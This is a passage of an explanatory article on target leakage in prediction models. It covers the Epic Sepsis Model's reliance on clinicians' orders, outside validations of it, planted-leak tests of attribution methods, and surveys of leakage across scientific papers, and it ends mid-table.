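The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the records software that Epic Systems sells, warns staff about patients who may develop sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals had already switched it on when University of Michigan researchers tested it. Unlike the heart-attack survey, a hospital's electronic record includes the time of every order, so the researchers could separate the scores from before and after clinicians acted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) reported that the model ranked patients no better than chance when they used only the scores from before clinicians acted.

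### What the alert calculates, and from what

The first version is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps its weights small. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

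Epic has described the inputs publicly only in general terms. Its director of nursing informatics, Emily Barey, told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, that the model has 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. She did not mention antibiotics, but Kamran and colleagues name them as a predictor, as does *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on corporate documents, reported that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. It is therefore well established that antibiotics were an input, but less clear whether other orders, such as those for blood cultures, were too.

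An antibiotic order is often a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, much as a lisinopril prescription was a sign of known hypertension in the Maine data. Epic's model predicted sepsis using a definition that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes as based on treatment and care, so the model could do well by recognizing patients whom doctors had already decided to treat.

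### The first outside validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the alert. They applied it to 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the alert flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

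The alert flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but about 660 of them received antibiotics before onset or within three hours of it. The alert might have helped the other 183, whom doctors had not treated in time. To find them, staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients, or about 38 for each of the 183.

In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defense, saying that in real use the model would likely have identified them when they might otherwise have been missed. The company also argued that Michigan's threshold was low and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model would also miss more cases at a higher threshold, and its AUROC would stay the same.

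This validation showed that the alert performed poorly but did not establish why. The results could have differed from Epic's because of different patients, a different definition of sepsis or leakage. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. In September 2021, STAT published an article, cited by Kamran and colleagues, whose headline suggested that certain variables might explain the poor performance.

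### Scores from before clinicians acted

Kamran and colleagues tested that suspicion on 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis (4.9%). They calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first sign that clinicians were responding to possible sepsis, which could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a measurement of lactate (which can rise when organs get too little oxygen).

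| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as among all patients, so an alert at that stage gave a doctor practically no information.

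The middle row is the usual way to test a sepsis model. It excludes every score after onset, but in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. Doctors may want to act much earlier still. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis.

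The AUROC also depended on which order set the cut-off. It was 0.61 before fluids were ordered and 0.53 before blood cultures. The University of Michigan's press release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), reports the 0.53 figure, which is slightly higher than the paper's main result of 0.47.

### Why an earlier cut-off exposes the problem

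Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 80 of them, always before those patients meet the sepsis criteria, and for 90 of the 900 others. Suppose also that an alert uses only the antibiotic order.

An ordinary test counts the scores up to the moment a patient meets the sepsis criteria. By then, 80% of the sepsis patients have a high score, compared with 10% of the others, so the AUROC is 0.85. Neither a timestamp check nor external validation at a hospital where doctors have the same habits would reveal a fault.

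If the test counts only scores from before the order, every patient has the same low score and the AUROC is 0.5. A model that relied on temperature and heart rate would keep some of its performance, since these can change before a doctor reacts. The earlier cut-off therefore separates what the model adds from what the doctor already suspected. Rebuilding the record as it stood at prediction time cannot do this, a problem Yang and colleagues described for test orders.

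Kamran and colleagues call the use of signs that treatment had begun label leakage. The term fits an alert meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, because it has to make its prediction before they first respond. The framework by Davis and colleagues implies that the same treatment order could be a fair input to a score with another purpose.

### How much of the fall came from the orders

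An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data of every kind. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first of the four orders, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders.

Moving the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order lowered Epic's AUROC by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The baseline model, which had no access to orders, fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the baseline's loss is a good guide to the effect of having less data, only about 0.06 of Epic's loss came from its reliance on clinicians' actions. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways. The alert's failure to warn doctors early is therefore much better established than the explanation that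 it relied on their actions.

Using each patient's highest score may have exaggerated the fall. The typical patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, while the typical patient without it stayed for 86, and a longer period gives more chances of a high score. If scores were random, a patient with 10 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 30 only a quarter of the time. Real scores for one patient resemble one another, so the effect would be much weaker, but it could help to explain an AUROC below 0.5. The same effect would raise the figure of 0.87, because patients with sepsis stayed longer than those without it, for a median of 268 hours.

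*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticizes most studies of these models for not validating them comprehensively, and notes that many authors evaluate them patient by patient. The comparison with the baseline model is more reliable than either AUROC alone, because choosing the highest score affects both models.

A small study in an emergency department is consistent with the Michigan results. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports that the study included 21 patients with sepsis and that doctors typically ordered antibiotics 5 minutes before the score reached 6. If the order itself raised the score, a model that recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes would show about that delay, but new test results could have raised the score at the same time.

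### What an attribution could have shown

Neither Kamran and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report SHAP values or the model's weights in their articles. It is unclear whether anyone has published such an analysis elsewhere. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the full formula and inputs were available to its customers' administrators, so some hospitals could have done one.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model is a logistic regression, so anyone with the formula could read the weight on antibiotics directly, without SHAP. This made it close to a glass-box model for Epic's customers, although it was a closed commercial product to most researchers and the public. The model had still reached hundreds of hospitals before outside tests exposed its weakness.

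Reading the weight on antibiotic orders would have shown how much an order could raise a patient's score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is a percentage risk and an antibiotic order adds 0.5 to the log-odds. An order would then raise a patient's score from 4% to 6.4%, above Michigan's threshold, although the only new information was the doctor's own decision. An auditor could also count how many past alerts would not have fired without that term.

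A chart of average SHAP values would have been less useful. Antibiotics near the top would look medically sensible, as creatinine did in the kidney models. The chart also couldn't show how well the alert worked before the order, which hospitals needed to know. Doctors' suspicion of sepsis can also enter the model through other inputs, such as a laboratory result that exists only because someone ordered the test. When Kamran and colleagues compared single orders, the AUROC fell most at the cut-off for blood cultures, not antibiotics.

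Researchers without the formula could not run SHAP, which needs the model's output for altered inputs. But with stored scores and order times, they could compare each patient's score just before and just after an antibiotic order. A consistent jump would suggest that the order raised the score, provided the patient's other measurements had not changed.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, before Kamran and colleagues published their 2024 study of the first. According to STAT, Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, which it told Becker's Hospital Review did not exist when it developed the original model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson quoted in Becker's said that other organizations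 had published evidence of the original model's benefits to patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

The new version combines many decision trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication administration and procedures among the model's inputs, so the new version still uses some of clinicians' actions. As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

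After a 2025 evaluation in emergency care, Wong and colleagues carried out the first validation of the new version at several health systems, covering 227,091 patient encounters. They too used the earlier cut-off, treating orders for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. They set each site's threshold so that the alert would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
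|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before an antibiotic order | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first of any of the orders | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over clinicians in correctly flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version's performance fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 with the earlier cut-off, which is good evidence that it does not depend heavily on these orders. It also did better than the original at all four sites, but the change in antibiotic inputs can't be credited with all of that improvement, because the hospitals had also tuned the new version to their own patients.

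This study's scores are not directly comparable with the 0.47 from 2024, because it included emergency visits that ended within hours, and many of those patients may have been easy to tell from patients with sepsis. Even the original model had an AUROC of up to 0.84 in this study before patients met the sepsis criteria, well above its pooled value of 0.65 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

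The new results also leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. Excluding patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

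Doctors' responses to the alert could also have inflated its scores. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. The alert was live during the study, so if it prompted a doctor to order both, the patient became more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. An earlier cut-off can't detect this because the orders come after the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so the effect was probably not large.

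### When a clinician's order is a fair input

Arguably, none of this matters if the alert still speeds up treatment. A doctor who orders a lactate test may be unsure whether the patient has sepsis, and a score that combines the order with vital signs might lead them to start antibiotics. On this view, the alert can come after signs of suspicion as long as it comes before treatment.

When Kamran and colleagues applied this more lenient standard, counting scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids whether or not staff had already ordered tests, the original model's AUROC was 0.55, only slightly better than chance. The revised model does far better by the same standard, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 before an antibiotic order.

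The best evidence for the counter-view is a randomized trial of the original model in 598 emergency department patients at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) covers the trial. Patients whose clinicians saw the alert received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. MetroHealth also reports that the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial ended early, which tends to exaggerate benefits, and it tested the alert together with a new workflow.

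The trial and the Michigan results are compatible. MetroHealth sent the alert to pharmacists as well as doctors, and a pharmacist can speed up a dose that a doctor has already ordered. In the small emergency department study, patients typically received antibiotics about 39 minutes after the score reached 6, although doctors had ordered them before then. An alert that fires only when a doctor already suspects sepsis could shorten that wait, but it wouldn't help a patient whose sepsis no one has noticed.

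## How well attribution finds leaks planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how often attribution misses a leak by adding leaked columns to a dataset, much as others planted flaws in EBMs. Because they know which columns leak, they can count how many an attribution method ranks near the top, how many it misses and how many legitimate columns it flags. But planted leaks may be easier or harder to find than the ones that billing rules and late data entry produce.

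In September 2026, Upendra and colleagues at the software company SAP published a test of this kind. Their method ranked leaked columns well when they were in the same table as the outcome, but it was much less reliable at deciding which columns to remove.

### Twenty leaked columns in linked tables

Companies usually keep their data in several linked tables. A database of clinical trials, for example, may have one table of studies, a second that links each study to the conditions it covers, and a third that describes the conditions. A model that predicts how a study turns out can draw on all three. The table of cases to be predicted, here the studies, is called the target table.

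The SAP team used a model that can do this. Like the tabular foundation models in the heart-attack study, it predicts new cases from a set of labelled examples. The team tested it on five yes-or-no tasks from three public databases, which cover clinical trials, social events and online advertisements.

The planted leaks were 20 columns made from the outcomes. Fourteen were in the target table, three in a table one link away and three in a table two links away. Some columns copied the outcome exactly. Others replaced it with a meaningless code, described it in words, covered only half of the rows or had errors in 10% to 50% of them. The column with 50% errors leaks nothing, because for a yes-or-no outcome it is no more accurate than a coin toss, so a perfect detector would flag only the other 19.

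The leaked columns were present only in the labelled examples, not in the cases the model had to predict. Leakage usually raises the test score, but here it tends to lower it, because the model can learn to rely on a leaked column and then has to predict without it. Much the same happens when a hospital model trained on leaked data is used on the ward.

### How Integrated Gradients scores a column

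The team ranked the columns by Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. For feature i of a case x, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output and x′ is a reference input, in this study all zeros. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with feature i. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference to the real case. The method averages the gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Upendra and colleagues approximated the integral with 12 steps.

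Integrated Gradients attributions, like SHAP values, add up to the difference between the output for the case and a reference output, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. For example, if F = x₁²x₂ and both features are 1 in the case and 0 in the reference, Integrated Gradients attributes two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂, while Shapley values attribute half to each.

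The team scored each column by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of two averages of the attribution's size, one over all the places where the column occurs and one over the strongest 10% of them. This should suit rare leaks better than the plain average in most SHAP charts. In the earlier example of hospital admissions, a code with five carriers in 1,000 had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, the same as a common feature with a very weak effect. The code's average over the strongest 10% of patients is about 0.27, so its combined score would be about 0.12, while the common feature's would stay at 0.05.

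### Good rankings and a poor cut-off

The AUROC in this test is the probability that a planted leak ranks above a legitimate column. For the first three columns of results, the team planted three leaks at a time, built in the same three ways at each distance:

| Database | Leaks in the target table | One table away | Two tables away | All 20 leaks | Share of the 20 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
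| Social events (two tasks) | 0.993 | 0.880 | 0.653 | 0.937 | 47.5% |
| Clinical trials (one task) | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.430 | 0.906 | 25% |
| Online advertisements (two tasks) | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.411 | 0.815 | 0% |

When the leaks were in the target table, attribution ranked them above legitimate columns with an AUROC above 0.9 on all five tasks. An auditor working down the ranking could still meet several legitimate columns before reaching the last leak. In the advertising database, which had 3 leaks and 30 original columns, an AUROC of 0.911 means that 8 of the 90 pairs of a leak and an original column were in the wrong order. When the leaks were two tables away from the target table, the ranking was close to chance or worse for most tasks.

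The last column of the table shows the results of using a cut-off to flag leaks. The team flagged a column if its score was far above the typical score for columns of the same type in the same table. This cut-off missed more than half of the leaks in every database, although the rankings for all 20 were fairly good. In the advertising database, the leaks often scored higher than the legitimate columns, but never high enough to be flagged.

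Attribution missed every leak in the advertising database, but this did no harm because the model predicted equally well with and without them. A simple decision tree could predict the outcome perfectly from the leaks when they were also present in the test cases. A leak that a model doesn't use is still a fault in the data, but attribution is a poor way to look for it.

False alarms were a bigger problem in the events database. When the team planted no leaks, the cut-off flagged 17 of the 125 original columns. With three leaks planted in the target table, it flagged 19 columns, including all three leaks. A developer could hardly have told from the number of flags whether the data leaked. The ranking was far more informative, since it placed all three leaks at the top on one of the two tasks.

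### When removing flagged columns made predictions worse

The team then deleted every flagged column and ran the model again. The table gives macro-F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect:

| Database and planted leaks | Without leaks | With leaks | After removing flagged columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, three in the target table | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| Events, three one table away | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.561 |
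| Events, three two tables away | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.528 |
| Events, all 20 | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.546 |
| Trials, three in the target table | 0.501 | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| Trials, all 20 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.443 |

In the events database, removal recovered about half of the loss from leaks in the target table. When the leaks were further from that table, removal made the model worse, because those leaks had not lowered the score and the model lost between 16 and 17 useful or at least legitimate columns on each task.

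The results for clinical trials show that a cut-off can avoid false alarms and still fail to improve the score. With three leaks in the target table, the cut-off flagged two of them and no legitimate columns, but removing those two did not improve the score. Removing the third as well brought the score back to its level without leaks. With all 20 leaks, the cut-off flagged five columns, all planted, and removing them lowered the score from 0.498 to 0.443. The model still had 15 planted columns to rely on, and it may have relied more on the worst of them.

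These numbers are at best a rough guide to how SHAP would do on a hospital dataset. The team calls the cut-off a heuristic and recommends using the scores for ranking rather than automatic removal. To save computing time, the team also applied Integrated Gradients to a simpler linear model, fitted to the same internal representation of the data, instead of the model that made the predictions. A column could therefore matter to one model and not to the other. In most real cases, the leak is present in the test data too.

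Upendra and colleagues chose not to use SHAP because it takes a lot of computation and its results depend on how it treats missing and correlated features. SHAP might have ranked the columns better or worse.

### A comparison with simpler checks

In a companion paper, Upendra and colleagues extended the test to 13 tasks and compared Integrated Gradients with two other ways to rank columns. One was mutual information, which measures how much a column's value reveals about the outcome without using the prediction model. The other was to remove each column in turn and measure how much the model's performance changed. The AUROCs for finding the planted leaks were:

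| Planted leaks | Integrated Gradients | Mutual information | Removing one column at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the target table | 0.906 | 0.689 | 0.866 |
| Three one table away | 0.568 | 0.574 | 0.374 |
| Three two tables away | 0.282 | 0.585 | 0.413 |
| All 20 | 0.763 | 0.614 | 0.661 |

Attribution did best where the leaks mattered most, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Each of the three leaks in the target table determines the outcome exactly, so no column could have higher mutual information with the outcome. A good implementation of mutual information ranking should have placed them at or near the top. It may have failed because columns with a different value in almost every row, such as names, can also appear to determine the outcome.

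The figure of 0.282 means that leaks two tables away usually ranked below legitimate columns, but it overstates how badly attribution did. The model ignores linked records dated at or after the time of prediction, and for several tasks this rule kept the planted columns from reaching the model at all, so their low attribution was correct. Some of the leaks that did reach it were weak, because a column two tables away had to average the outcomes of all the cases linked to it. In the clinical trials, that average matched a study's own outcome only about 65% of the time.

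The companion paper also tested a more realistic use of attribution, in which someone inspects only the top five columns. Those five included at least one leak in 88% of the tests with three leaks in the target table and in 94% of the tests with all 20. The 88% is more impressive because only about 5% of the columns in those tests were leaks, so five random columns would include one only about 23% of the time. With all 20 leaks, about a quarter of the columns were leaks, and five random columns would include one about 75% of the time. When the leaks were one table away, the top five included one in 12% of tests, and when they were two tables away, it never did.

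For automatic removal, the companion paper used a different rule that flagged the top 10% of columns. With all 20 leaks planted, it found 29% of them. It could not have found much more than 40%, because there were more leaks than columns it could flag. The repairs were again unreliable. On one task, the rule removed all three leaks along with ten original columns, and the model did worse than before.

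The team also tried a case with no planted columns, using a database of sales orders with several fields that a company might want to predict, such as shipping terms and sales office. When the model predicted one of these fields, the others were present in the labelled examples but missing from the new cases. This lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.362 to 0.293, and removing the flagged columns raised it only to 0.294. These fields are closer to what an auditor would meet in practice, although they leak only if staff fill them in after the prediction is due.

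### Credit divided among similar columns

Several of the planted columns carried the same information, which makes each one harder to detect. Upendra and colleagues suggest this is one reason the cut-off missed the third leak in the clinical trials. SHAP can miss leaks for the same reason.

In the example of 1,000 admissions, the palliative-care code had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.64. Suppose the hospital's export contains the same information in five identical columns, perhaps because billing, pharmacy and nursing systems each recorded it, and the model relies on all five equally. Each column would then have a mean absolute value of about 0.13 (0.64 / 5). An ordinary feature in that example had a value of 0.70, so it would rank far above each of them, and a chart of the top ten features in a large model might include none of the five.

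A glass-box model could split the effect among five terms, much as an EBM splits an effect among the curves of correlated features. A reader would then see five terms that each multiply the odds of death by 2.7, a believable effect for many serious diagnoses, instead of one that multiplies them by nearly 150.

Sorting by the largest SHAP value for any single patient still works in this example, but it would fail with seven copies instead of five. A patient with the code had a value of 4.66. Split evenly across the five columns, that would be 0.93 each, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary feature. Across seven, it would be only 0.67 each.

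Credit is not always divided equally among the copies. A tree model might use one copy for nearly every split, giving it almost all the credit. If the developer then deleted that copy and retrained the model, another could take its place. Removing one column at a time, as in the companion paper, can miss the leak because the remaining copies make up for the one removed. That method's AUROC fell from 0.866 with three leaks to 0.661 with all 20, which is consistent with this problem, although six of the 20 were also in more distant tables.

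A better approach is to add up the SHAP values of related columns for each patient, then average the absolute values of these sums across patients. For the five copies, this gives 0.64 again. Neji and colleagues reported their water-quality results by group in this way, and found that temperature, humidity, gas resistance and the distorted copies of these columns had about 67% of the total importance. But they already knew which columns were copies. In hospital data, a developer would have to notice that a palliative-care code, a do-not-resuscitate order and a transfer to a hospice all reveal much the same thing. Correlations can suggest such groups, but they will also group legitimate features, such as two blood tests for kidney function.

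### Leaks that no single column carries

Some faults inflate a test score without adding information to any particular column. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured five common mistakes in preparing data. All five let test cases influence training, so they are contamination rather than target leakage in the sense used here. The benchmark leaves out outcome proxies and measurements taken after the outcome. Sharma ran each mistake on eight datasets with three types of model and five random splits, and compared every result with a correct analysis of the same split, for a total of 600 comparisons.

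| Mistake | Average rise in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average outcome, test cases included (target encoding) | 0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
| Choosing features by their relationship with the outcome in all cases | 0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Rescaling features with the averages of all cases | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
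| Filling in missing values with the medians of all cases | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

Sharma did not test whether attribution could detect any of these mistakes, but the way they work suggests that a SHAP chart would miss the copied test cases, as it would have missed the near-identical readings in the water-quality data. Random forests gained the most from the copies, 0.026 on average, probably because they are good at memorising individual cases. Rescaling and filling in medians spread a tiny influence over many columns and made practically no difference to the score in these datasets, though other data or other ways of filling gaps could give a different result.

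Target encoding is the exception, because one column does carry the leak. Suppose a model replaces each patient's postcode with the death rate among the five patients who live there. If the calculation includes a test patient who died, that death alone raises the patient's own value by 0.2. Sharma used random categories with no relationship to the outcome, so any importance for that column in a SHAP chart would have been suspicious. A real postcode might well predict death, so its importance could easily seem legitimate. The leak had a much stronger effect with small categories, raising the AUROC of logistic regression by 0.059 with two cases per category and by 0.006 with 50.

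Leakage from feature selection is harder to classify. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept the 25 features most closely related to the outcome. When the selection included the test cases, some noise columns were kept because they happened to match the test outcomes. SHAP could show that the model relied on these columns, and anyone who knew they were noise would see the problem, but in a study of thousands of genes nobody would know which features were noise.

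The averages understate how much these mistakes can inflate AUROC, because a correct analysis already reached 0.98 or more on four of the eight datasets, which left little room for a rise. On a survey about extramarital affairs, target encoding raised the AUROC by 0.098.

A much larger leak can come from changes too small for a person to see. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-Leakage*, studied a standard method for making a model ignore a variable, such as depression when detecting attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech. The method uses linear regression to predict each feature from the depression score, then subtracts the prediction. In data on 126 people with 6,016 speech features, subtracting the effects of age, sex, education and depression raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, even though the subtraction should remove information. Subtracting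 the effect of depression alone raised it to 0.91.

Suppose the method is used to remove depression from a yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, that 50.0% of depressed people and 50.2% of the others have. Because depression is also a yes-or-no variable, the method subtracts each group's average, so the depressed people end up with values of 0.500 or −0.500 and the others with 0.498 or −0.502. The original feature was almost unrelated to depression, but the adjusted one identifies every depressed person, and a decision tree can separate the four values with three cuts. Depression was strongly related to ADHD in these data, so a model that recovers depression can appear to detect ADHD.

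Hamdan and colleagues noticed the problem because the score rose when it should have fallen. They then shuffled each feature among the participants before subtracting the effect of depression. Shuffled features can't predict ADHD, so the AUROC should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.84. A SHAP ranking of the same model would have listed speech features, which everybody expected it to use.

A glass-box model could have made the leak easier to notice. In one demonstration, the researchers subtracted the effect of the outcome from two yes-or-no features of heart patients. The decision tree shrank from 117 nodes to five, and its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.99. Anyone who read the smaller tree would have seen that it split patients on tiny differences in a feature that should have had only two values.

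*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses "label leakage" for an unrelated problem, in which an explanation such as SHAP, computed for the true class, reveals the label even if none of the model's inputs leak.

### Whether people notice what the plots show

These rankings help only if someone recognises the leak. The experiments that planted flaws in EBMs did not test this, because a language model looked for the flaws. It is hard to find a study that planted target leaks and counted how many of them people found using SHAP or an EBM.

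In the closest test of this, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*) took census data and replaced the age of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. They describe this as a missing-value bug, but it also plants a leak. The usual task with these data is to predict who earns more than $50,000, and because only high earners had their ages replaced, an age of exactly 38 becomes evidence of a high income.

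The researchers recruited 80 people online, in four groups of 20, and asked them to judge whether a model's training data contained the bug. Each group saw scatter plots for 1,000 cases and had 15 practice questions with feedback. The groups then answered 15 more questions:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Program trained on the same information |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 67.4% | 100% |
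| Contributions from a GAM | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME values | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

SHAP and the GAM both helped, with no significant difference between them. The program's perfect score shows that the plots contained everything needed to detect the bug, yet people got about a third of the answers wrong even after being taught what to look for. These participants were not data scientists, but an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite let data scientists explore SHAP and GAM plots freely. Only 4 of 11 mentioned the missing values, and 3 mentioned a second planted bug, duplicate columns.

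The program's accuracy fell to 84% for SHAP and 88% for the GAM with ten cases instead of 1,000. A bar chart of average importance probably wouldn't have helped, because the clue is a cluster of points at one age.

A readable model can make people less likely to catch a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

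The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not, even though the cause of the error was on their screen. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model.

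The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. The later experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

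The participants were members of the public judging single predictions, so the size of the effect may differ for developers looking for a leaked column. But both remedies would be easy to try in an audit. Before opening the SHAP chart, a developer could write down which inputs should be available and roughly how much each should matter. The chart could also show, beside each feature, when staff record it.

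## How often attribution, rather than another check, caught the leak

Experiments with planted leaks measure how well attribution can detect a leak, but not how often it has alerted anyone to a real one. No published study seems to have counted leaks by the activity that first raised suspicion. Such a count could exist under another name, because researchers in different fields use different terms for the same errors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) encountered this problem when they surveyed leakage across the sciences in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, and they present their total as a lower bound.

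### A list of 648 affected papers

The 2023 survey drew on 22 articles that reported errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to cover 41 articles, 30 fields and 648 affected papers. One review of machine learning in law accounts for 156 of those papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from not separating training and test data properly: having no test set, preprocessing the training and test data together, selecting features using all the data, and leaving duplicates on both sides of the split. Three concern the choice of test cases, which may be older than the training data, related to the training cases, or unrepresentative of the population of interest. Only one type, the use of illegitimate features, covers target leakage. They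 do not subdivide it, because judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the specific problem.

Their example of an illegitimate feature is a patient's use of blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts hypertension. They argue that the model would not have this information for a new patient, and that the prediction would be trivial if it did. In the Maine data, the prescriptions were already on record when the model ran, so only the second argument applies.

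Seven of the 41 entries in the online list mention illegitimate features. Together they cover 228 papers, but five of the seven also mention other errors, and the list doesn't give the number of papers with each error. The number of listed papers with an illegitimate feature could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 225. The maximum is 225 rather than 228 because only one of the four papers in the civil-war entry had this fault.

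The list does not record how anyone discovered the errors. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most of the reviews they collected examined only the text of the papers, not the code or data. Those reviewers could find a leak only if the paper described its cause, for example by naming the leaked column.

### The code of 12 civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction is a good example of code review. Political scientists had begun to predict civil wars from features such as national income, poverty and type of government, and several papers reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, identifies the complex models as random forests, gradient-boosted trees and AdaBoost.

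A search produced 124 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed these to the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. They looked for errors in the text and the code, corrected any they found and reran the analysis.

They found leakage in four papers, all published in leading journals:

| Paper | Error | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
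| Muchlinski and colleagues | Filled in missing values in the training and test data together | Contamination |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | Incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values | Contamination |
| Wang | Incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values | Contamination |
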